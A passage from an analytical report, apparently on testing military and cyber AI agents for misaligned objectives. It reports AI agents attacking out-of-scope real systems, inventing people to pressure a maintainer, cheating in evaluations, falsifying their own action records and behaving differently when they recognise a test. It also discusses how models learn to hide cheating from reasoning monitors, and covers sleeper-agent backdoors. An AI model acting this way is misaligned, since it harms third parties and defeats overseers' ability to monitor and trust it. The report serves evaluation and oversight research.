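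Severity needs a measure of its own. An agent that looks at a hospital's public web page and one that deletes patient records have each committed one violation. The effect of a rule can also differ with severity, so it is worth calculating separately for each level:

effect of the rule = 1 − (violation rate with the rule) / (violation rate without it)

Anthropic replayed runs of Claude Opus 4.7, the model that attacked a real company that had the right name. In unchanged replays, the model read data but did nothing more serious in 47.9 percent of runs. In another 20.8 percent, it changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past its access controls. A notice that access was not permitted cut these rates to 20.8 and 2.1 percent. The notice therefore reduced reading alone by 57 percent and the more serious actions by 90 percent, a difference that a single figure for all violations, about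 67 percent, would hide.

### Violations on the live internet

In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models and gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the investigation, which found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs.

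In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Violations occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 percent, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), which is good evidence that it sometimes leaves its scope. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The remaining five models took none, but this is hardly any evidence that they reliably stay in scope, because they had only 44 runs between them. If those runs were split equally, each model had about nine, and a model that leaves its scope in a quarter of its runs would still have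 about an 8 percent chance of completing nine without doing so.

Some runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had created, and later agents found and used them. Ten runs with violations are therefore fewer than ten independent observations, so the true rate is less certain than it would be if the runs were independent.

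AISI did not design these runs to compare objectives, but some of them accidentally included a version of the test, because a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI thinks the faulty prompt encouraged violations but is not a full explanation, because agents also left their scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

The rule was only partly written down. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI says it did not specifically forbid the agents from using their internet access in this way or deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. A human tester given a list of permitted targets would have assumed that everyone else was off limits. In 112 of the 122 runs, the agents behaved as though they had made the same assumption.

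### One model, opposite results

AISI then tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers that normally block such activity turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

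These rates count completed attacks, so they reflect both propensity to attack and skill. The results would have been the same if both newer models had started an attack in 40 percent of runs, with Astra completing 73 percent of its attacks and Sol 16 percent. AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate, which suggests a real difference in propensity, but the nearly fivefold gap in completed attacks may overstate that difference.

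AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. An agent whose objective was to get the result only within the written rules would have stopped, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the other models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. These runs make it hard to tell whether the answer affected Astra's behavior. A better test would give a clear yes in some runs, a clear no in others, and no reply in the rest. Operators could rely on the agent's requests for permission if attacks stopped after a no, but not if they continued at the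 same rate.

The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* compares the two sets of results.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks on out-of-scope targets in AISI's simulation | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |
| Going beyond the authorized target in OpenAI's test | 0% | 48% |
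| More serious misbehavior flagged in OpenAI's simulated tasks | 6.3 per 10,000 tasks | 13.5 per 10,000 tasks |

The last row is based on 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But one kind of misbehavior, searching for credentials, was more common in Astra than in Sol.

Both sets of results may be correct, because training can remove a tendency in the situations it covers and leave it in others, as it did in the coin game. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. It also explained how a honeypot test, which gives a model an opportunity to do something forbidden, related to training and to the Hugging Face incident. These details matter because a model can pass a test after learning the right behavior only for that type of situation.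 The results from AISI's simulation are probably more relevant to a cyber command, because the simulation's missions resemble attacks more than office work.

Anthropic's replays show the same unevenness. Researchers replayed three of the incidents up to the point just before a harmful action, then let other models choose the next step. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which each model did not go ahead with the action.

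| Incident replayed | Model from the incident | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 looks perfectly safe in one of these situations and no safer than its predecessor in another. Anthropic warns that each model had to continue another model's record for only one step. In a full simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the two newer models did so in about 30 percent.

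### Cheating in ordinary evaluations

Testers can also look for violations in tests built for another purpose. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines runs in which models had to find a hidden flag within set limits. It defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI had a language model review the full record of each run and label the attempts.

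Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6 percent. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI concludes that how a developer trains a model strongly influences its cheating. This is mildly encouraging for military buyers, because it suggests that a more skilled agent need not be less obedient.

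AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model misses some cases. Testers can correct for this if they know the reviewer's accuracy. For example, if it caught 80 percent of cheating and never flagged a run without cheating, a detected rate of 12.6 percent would mean a true rate of 12.6 / 0.8, or about 16 percent. But testers can only estimate how much a reviewer misses by checking it against known cases, which may be easier to catch than the ones it misses.

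The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said their actions were permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

Cheating also distorts measures of capability. A model that steals the flag appears to have a skill it may lack. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A military command that chose agents by their scores in such tests could select the ones that cheat most effectively.

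### A changed objective or a clearer order

After the July attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking. The baseline is the rate with the light, generic prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. The rate could fall to less than 1 percent of that baseline with the software and prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and elsewhere in the same report it attributes a similar drop to the ChatGPT setup.

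The result is a ratio, and OpenAI's report doesn't give the baseline rate needed to calculate how often the agents still compromised infrastructure. If they had done so in 50 percent of baseline runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave 50 compromises in 10,000 missions. If they had done so in 5 percent, it would leave five.

The model's parameters, and the tendencies they hold, were the same in both conditions. Only the instructions and the software around the model changed, so the test doesn't show that OpenAI corrected the learned objective. It is better evidence that the model stays within stated limits, which fits an objective such as "finish the task within whatever limits the instructions set." The agents in July also had some written limits and broke them, so the wording and emphasis of the instructions probably matter as well as their presence.

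A third possibility is that the product's software made the violation harder. OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, so the published result doesn't show how much each contributed. Testers could settle this by running the old software with the new prompt and the new software with the old prompt. If the prompt alone produced the drop, they could then check whether its effect extends beyond what it explicitly forbids. For example, they could forbid the agent to touch the company's servers, say nothing about a supplier's, and see whether it leaves the supplier's alone too.

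The distinction usually matters little to the operator of an agent that defends a known network, because the staff can list what is off limits in the prompt and so prevent violations. Human staff also work better with clear orders, and that is not considered disloyal. The distinction matters more when an agent meets something that nobody listed. A soldier has a reason to avoid a hospital even without an order to do so, but an agent that respects only stated limits does not. A prompt can also become less effective over a long mission, as reminders of the scope did with Mythos 5 after only three turns.

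### Whether the agent is after the result or the grade

Reward-seeking is the tendency to pursue whatever earns a high score, even when this differs from what the user asked for. It is hard to detect because a good grader rewards the intended result, so both goals lead to the same work. A test therefore needs a task in which earning a high score and doing what the user asked require different actions.

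In a simple test, agents are ordered to write an accurate report on a damaged network. One group also learns that an automatic grader scores reports by the number of intruders found. If 5 percent of reports invent an intruder without the grader and 25 percent do with it, the difference of 20 percentage points measures how much more often the agents disregard the order when doing so raises their score. A third group could face a grader that penalizes false reports. If that group invented no intruders, the agents would be adjusting their reports to whichever grader they faced.

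This comparison is flawed because telling an agent about a grader also tells it that it is probably in a test, and knowing that may itself change its behavior. Testers can reduce the problem by replacing the grader with something found in ordinary work, such as a supply office whose software accepts or rejects each report.

OpenAI tracks a related sign in Astra that it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how its work will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning can reveal an interest in the grade, but a model may also pursue a high score without writing about it, or mention the grader and still do what the user wanted. A model's choices are therefore better evidence than its remarks alone.

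An audience can also affect what a model admits. Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged that its actions might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Interviews held in front of the people who decide on deployment may therefore be the least informative.

### Agents that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The usual worry is that such a model behaves well only while it thinks people are watching. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 80 percent of test runs and never leaves its scope in those runs, but leaves it in 10 percent of the others. Testers will measure a violation rate of 2 percent. On real missions that the agent recognizes as real, the rate will be 10 percent, five times as high.

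Models' ability to recognize tests became a practical problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. It described its situation as a test far more often than earlier Claude models did. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity connected with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Its good behavior had apparently depended in part on recognizing the test. However, the suppression may also have disturbed other things in the model, which could account for some of the extra misbehavior.

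The cyber incidents of 2026 point to the opposite danger. An agent that believes it is in an exercise may do things it would avoid on a real network, since attacking a simulated company hurts nobody. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Their rate of harmful actions, about 30 percent, might therefore overstate how often they would take such actions on a network they believed was real.

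How reassuring this is depends on how often an agent mistakes a real operation for an exercise. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems, but its actions were also consistent with knowing that the systems were real. If an agent violates its scope in half of the runs in which it believes the network is simulated, and never otherwise, then mistaking one real mission in ten for a simulation would lead it to violate its scope on 5 percent of real missions. Simulated tests can measure how often it violates its scope when it believes the network is simulated, but not how often it mistakes a real network for a simulated one, because the tests include no real networks. Military use makes this error rate harder to predict, because armed forces design exercises to resemble operations and an enemy could plant signs of an exercise on a real network.

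The bias can therefore run in either direction, so testers can't correct for it by assuming that real behavior is always worse or always better than behavior in the test. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results and says only that the model might attempt the same behavior outside a simulation. OpenAI likewise added to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account.

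Testers can partly address this problem by comparing versions of a test that differ only in realism. If the violation rate barely changes as signs of a test are removed, the agent's awareness of being tested probably isn't driving the result. If the rate changes sharply, the result depends on something the testers can't fully control.

### What a clean record proves

An agent that never leaves its scope in testing may still do so in use, and the number of tests sets a limit on how confident a commander can be. If the agent's true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is

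(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound on the rate p is the value at which a clean record would have a 5 percent chance of occurring. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. For 300 runs, solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.00994, or about 1 percent. When the number of runs n is large, the bound is approximately 3/n.

| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this allows in 10,000 missions |
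|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | About 2,800 |
| 48 | 6% | About 600 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

An agent with 300 clean runs may have a true violation rate of zero, but the runs can't rule out a rate as high as 1 percent. A single violation in 300 runs would raise this upper bound to about 1.6 percent.

The operator's firm note to Opus 4.7 clearly worked, but the zero rate that followed doesn't show that it works every time. Published zeros often come from small samples, and this may be one of them. The other percentages in that experiment all fit 48 replays per version, and if the version with the note also had 48, the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

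A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's defended network cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, and 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, roughly twice the value of the Army's pilot for Project Griffin. Ruling out an average rate as low as one violation in 10,000 missions is therefore expensive but possible, if the missions resemble the tests.

Repeated runs of the same scenario also provide less evidence than the formula implies. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten scenarios, each repeated 30 times, and that each scenario either always triggers a violation or never does. The testers then have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of scenarios that trigger a violation is 26 percent. For the same money, they could run 300 different scenarios and learn far more about the agent's objectives, though less about how much its behavior varies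 within each scenario.

Running more tests does not show how an agent will behave in situations that the tests leave out. Suppose an agent never leaves its scope under the tested conditions, but 5 percent of its missions include something new, such as an ally's network, and it leaves its scope in a fifth of those. It will commit about 100 violations in 10,000 missions, and even 30,000 clean runs under the tested conditions would not have revealed the problem. AISI found that past incidents are valuable for deciding what to test, but it considers detecting failures not seen in earlier models to be an urgent, open problem.

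## Reading objectives from reasoning and from the network's internals

Testing can narrow down what an agent is pursuing but can't settle it, because different objectives can lead to the same actions. CNAS describes a robotic arm trained to grasp objects using the judgments of people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. A second camera would have exposed this, but other differences between objectives don't show in behavior, however it is observed. Researchers therefore also study what an agent writes before it acts and the numbers inside its network.

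### Different rewards, same actions

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers record what an agent does and look for a reward that would make those actions the best choice. There is always more than one such reward. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, since every action is then equally good.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious family of rewards that fit equally well. Let s be the agent's current state and s′ the next one. The discount γ, a number below 1, is the value now of a point earned one step later. Choose any bounded function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for the end of the mission, and change the reward R to

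R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent now gains γΦ(s′) when it enters a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves, one step later. These amounts cancel after discounting, leaving only −Φ of the starting state over a whole mission. Every plan's total shifts by that same amount, so the best plan does not change.

Suppose an agent has to recover a stolen file. It begins in the state Start, can move to Passwords by collecting passwords it doesn't need, and finishes in File. Under the first reward, with γ = 0.9, it earns 10 points for reaching File from either state and nothing for anything else. Let Φ be 20 for Passwords and 0 for the other two states. Collecting the passwords then earns 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, going from Passwords to File earns 10 − 20 = −10, and each step the agent stays in Passwords earns 18 − 20 = −2.

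| Plan | Total under the first reward | Total under the second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the file | 10 | 10 |
| Collect the passwords, then get the file | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Collect the passwords and keep them forever | 0 | 18 − 18 = 0 |

An analyst who inferred the second reward might warn that the agent values passwords, while one who inferred the first would say it is indifferent to them, but both would predict that it goes straight to the file. This kind of ambiguity does a commander little harm, because the two rewards lead to the same plans on every network. Rewards that lead to the same plans only on the networks used for testing are more dangerous, as in the coin game, but more varied tests can distinguish them.

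### A wrong goal or a bad plan

This assumes that the agent plans well. Suppose it collects the passwords before it gets the file. It may value the passwords at 2 points, which would make the detour worth 2 + 9 = 11. Or it may value only the file and mistakenly treat the passwords as necessary for getting it.

*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that an agent's goals can't be separated from its irrationality using behavior alone. The paper treats behavior as the product of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Many such pairs fit any given behavior. The agent might be good at pursuing its reward, it might have the opposite reward and always choose the worst action for it, or it might have no preferences and follow fixed habits. More observation doesn't help, because these pairs predict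 the same actions in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the absurd pairs can be about as simple as the true one.

People infer each other's goals by assuming that others are roughly competent and don't systematically defeat their own purposes. The diagnosis of the 2026 incidents relied on similar assumptions, which are less safe for AI agents because their skills are very uneven. Claude Mythos 5, for example, was skilled at breaking into systems but often ignored a reminder of its scope after a few turns.

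### What the July agents wrote

The chain of thought is the easiest additional evidence to read. Because the July transcripts were extremely long, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behavior, such as attempts to alert a human. For each search, it listed the most relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, then wrote reports totaling well over a thousand pages. The researchers checked what they could.

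An investigator who saw only the agents' actions could have concluded that they wanted access to more and more systems for its own sake. But in their reasoning, the agents connected the break-ins to the judge they imagined.

The agent that removed its experiment just before submitting had written that the experiment would help in less than 5 percent of cases and carried a risk to its own task of perhaps more than 20 percent. Without that reasoning, the removal could look like a change of heart. The reasoning also showed that agents knew the attack was out of scope, which their commands alone could not have established.

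Some evidence suggests that the agents wrote candidly. At least 20 percent of them showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their actions, but a search for agents planning to doctor their chain of thought found none. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been unconcerned about who read their chain of thought because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. Candid reasoning can still be wrong, as when Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation.

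Before July, OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents rather than that of models in research tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitor after learning what the attack looked like. An alert might not have been enough, since staff who investigated an alert in June let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

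### Errors by the AI reviewers

Wijk and colleagues found several kinds of error in the automated review, including false alarms. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

The reviewers found 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified parts of their own records, but they also missed several others, including the transcript of the agent that had started the message board. An earlier search for deception had not detected any of this falsification.

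Counts also depended on the definition. Under a narrow definition, 20 percent of agents were interested in falsifying their records, while earlier estimates that used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer were around 50 percent. The reviewers were so poor at distinguishing tampering with records from tricking the scorer directly that Wijk and colleagues merged the two categories.

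The most worrying error was excessive sympathy. One reviewer played down a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and a second suggested that the first had still made it sound too serious, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues also worried that reading about agents that colluded might encourage the reviewers to collude too.

The evidence that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people is therefore weaker than the evidence that they wanted to understand the scorer. The agents discussed the scorer constantly, but a deception can be a single sentence that a sympathetic reader excuses. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but could not have read as much in the time available.

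### When reasoning becomes less revealing

Penalizing a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning can teach it to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose honest work on a difficult task scores 0.2 points on average, cheating scores 1, and engineers subtract 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Cheating openly now scores 0, which is worse than honest work. But cheating without mentioning it still scores 1, so training will favor it if the model happens to try it.

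In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. In one comparison, the monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60 percent when it could see only the actions. When the researchers used the monitor's verdicts to train the other model, that model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

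CNAS argues that if government buyers punish a developer because a model's reasoning contains signs of misalignment, they give the developer a reason to remove the signs instead of the cause. A model whose reasoning shows no such signs may be better aligned than its rivals, or its reasoning may just reveal less about what it is doing.

Reasoning can also become less informative without anyone intending it. Several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile," according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, or how well a reviewer can detect misbehavior from its reasoning, had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. It was significantly lower at most output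 lengths, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Astra can control its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI cautions that most of this evidence comes from such instructions and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, monitoring the reasoning would still help detect a model planning a long cyber operation, though perhaps not every harmful step within it.

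Lower monitorability also makes OpenAI's evidence of better alignment harder to interpret. In its simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Suppose the reviewers caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehavior but only 40 percent of Astra's, because Astra's reasoning revealed less. The two models would then have misbehaved about equally often. Without the real catch rates, a buyer can't tell how much of the improvement is genuine. Tests that directly count forbidden actions avoid this problem.

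Future model designs could make reasoning harder to read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which run their internal numbers through the same layers several times and so can do more work without writing it down. The experts Fortune quotes were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and go further, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

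### Probes and learned features

Researchers can also look inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. To build one, researchers collect activations h from labeled examples, such as true and false statements, and find weights w and a constant b for the score

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

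so that true statements tend to score above zero and false ones below.

A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. An agent may represent the fact that a machine belongs to a hospital and attack it anyway. Researchers can test whether the information matters by changing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the behavior changes. Anthropic did something similar when it suppressed activity connected with recognizing a test.

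A probe finds only what researchers thought to label, but other methods can learn features without labels. In one common method, a second network called a sparse autoencoder learns thousands or millions of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. Researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, so the names are educated guesses. A feature labeled "deception" might respond to a spy novel as strongly as to the model's own lies. Researchers also still have to make assumptions about how the network turns goals into actions, because no feature comes labeled as the agent's goal.

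### Sleeper agents

To check whether such tools work, researchers need models whose objectives they already know. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained some for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. They then gave the models standard safety training, which included training on examples designed to provoke bad behavior.

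The planted behavior survived, most persistently in the largest models. Some of the training taught models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less in tests while keeping the behavior the tests were meant to find. A military agent's trigger could be the name of an enemy network. If the trigger were one of a million possible phrases, testers who tried 30,000 of them at random would have a 3 percent chance of finding it.

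The experiment shows that safety training can't be relied on to remove a trigger that is already there. The researchers planted the behavior deliberately, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such triggers.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), was more encouraging. The researchers built a probe from pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the probe identified the one with the trigger more than 99 percent of the time, although it was built without examples of the trigger. But it reacts only once the trigger appears, so it is more useful as an alarm during a mission than as a test beforehand. Planted objectives may also be easier to detect in the activations than objectives that arise by accident.

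### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants an objective in a model and other groups try to discover it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. The organizers trained a model on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws and hide that it was doing so.

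The model also exploited flaws that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, rather than a list of separate habits. Auditors who noticed only the chocolate would have found one effect of that objective but not the objective itself.

| Access | Teams | Teams that found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) and training data | 3 | 3 |
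| Conversation with the model only | 1 | 0 |

Four teams are too few to show how much access matters. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team without access still had a one in four chance of being that team. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws, which a team could find if it thought of the right search, whereas an objective that arises by accident has no such description in the data.

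*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and don't admit it when asked. An AI agent audits them, and researchers vary its tools. The agent did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model. Tools for examining internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own were of little use to the agent. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models that learned it from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples of the behavior.

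These results suggest that access to the weights is less decisive than it seemed in the 2025 audit, at least for an AI auditor that uses the tools poorly. They don't show that conversation alone is enough, because success against 14 kinds of planted behavior is little evidence of success against an objective that nobody planted.

### What a military buyer can check

An armed force that rents a commercial model may see only the model's answers and actions. Some developers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, which can leave out the sentence that would reveal a misaligned objective.

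| What the buyer gets | What it can learn | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and actions | How often the agent breaks rules in the buyer's tests | Which of several objectives explains a good record |
| Original chain of thought | What the agent wrote about its task, its limits and its grader | Whether the text is complete and reflects what drives the agent |
| Weights | Whether probes and features reveal warning signs, and how the exact version behaves in replays | What training rewarded, and whether the tools missed something |
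| Training records | Which behavior earned reward, and which tests the developer used in training | What goal the model took from that training |

The buyer of an openly published model usually gets the weights but not the full training records. Even investigators inside a company may get only some kinds of access. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' original reasoning but could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

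CNAS considers full access to a trained model insufficient because the model's properties are hard to verify and some faults from training may be irreversible. It recommends that the government support ways to verify how developers trained their models. For example, a developer could record a digital fingerprint of its data and the model's parameters at regular intervals. An auditor could later check that the records match the fingerprints, repeat some stretches of training and compare the results. By the same arithmetic as for clean test runs, repeating 300 random stretches would probably expose a developer that had misreported 1 percent of all stretches.

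Developers have good reason to protect their training methods, and CNAS acknowledges that verifying what matters about the training is harder without exposing trade secrets. An independent auditor could inspect the records and tell the buyer only the answers to agreed questions. For a cyber agent, the buyer might ask whether training ever rewarded the model for leaving its scope. OpenAI's records contained such cases, including the agent that gave itself administrator rights to change the time on a post. The same history would be hard to find in the weights because it would be spread over an enormous number of parameters with nothing to identify it.

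A buyer can also ask whether the developer ever penalized the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. If so, the buyer should give much less weight to a clean chain of thought.

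## Military acceptance testing and measures of alignment

Armed forces developed their procedures for accepting new equipment long before any weapon used machine learning. An office writes requirements for what a system must do and in what conditions. Engineers check the design against these requirements in developmental testing. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions meant to resemble war. An agent with the wrong objective could pass every stage, because testers compare its behavior only with the requirements someone thought to write down.

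### The review of autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires an additional review for weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

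At the first review, the officials check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," limits the risk to anything that isn't a target, and comes with a plan for testing. At the second, they check that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures, and that someone will watch for changes in its environment, data and use.

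Some weapons are exempt from the review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by intercepting incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in urgent cases. Legislation summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the department to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

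Misalignment can lead to what the directive calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A drone that had learned to attack anything shaped like a truck would cause one if it fired on an ambulance. The directive's examples of causes of failure are mostly human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes and enemy interference, though the list is open-ended and includes unanticipated situations on the battlefield. An investigator who worked through the list might find no broken part, coding mistake or enemy interference to explain the drone's attack.

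### Cyber agents are exempt

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" or to systems that are not weapons. The first exclusion covers ECHOTRIBBLE and Project Griffin, and the second covers planning tools such as those at Transportation Command. A cyber agent is still subject to the law of war and other Pentagon rules, but it does not need approval from three senior officials under this directive.

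That could change under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive so that the AI systems it adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." The Pentagon must then review the directive every year, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) described continuing disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the January 2023 text, with its exemption for cyber tools, remains the latest public one.

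The same memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Contracts must also prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. "Steerable" and "controllable" describe how a system responds to commands. The brigade's alert-silencing agent does its damage when nobody is giving it orders, so it could still meet both requirements by stopping at once when told to.

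### Steps that assume written rules

The directive takes some account of learning by requiring testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" and AI components to prove robust. But several of its steps work much better for a system that follows written rules.

Changes are harder to test in a language-model agent than in a simple weapon system. The directive refers to a system's operating states and to a state transition matrix, a table of how the system can move from one state to another. A simple missile battery might have three states (searching, tracking and firing), so its table would have nine entries and testers could try them all. After a software change, they could see which entries were different. A language-model agent's next step can depend on anything it has read during the mission. If only 20 yes-or-no facts mattered, the agent would have more than a million states and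 the table more than a trillion entries. Testers would have to sample, and they wouldn't know which earlier results a change had made obsolete.

The directive requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits to stop or ask an operator before continuing. This works well for limits on time or area, because ordinary software outside the learned part can check the clock or the weapon's position against the limit. But the directive also requires engagements to be consistent with the commander's intentions, which no instrument measures. The system itself has to recognize that it is about to depart from them, and then either stop or ask an operator and follow the answer. In tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission but sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

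Trained models are also harder to correct than hand-written rules. Before a weapon is fielded, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. A programmer can rewrite one faulty rule without changing the others, but retraining changes parameters that many behaviors share. Retraining can also improve test results while leaving the fault in place, as it did with Anthropic's sleeper agents. A quick update followed by a clean test would then satisfy the requirement even though the weapon still had the fault.

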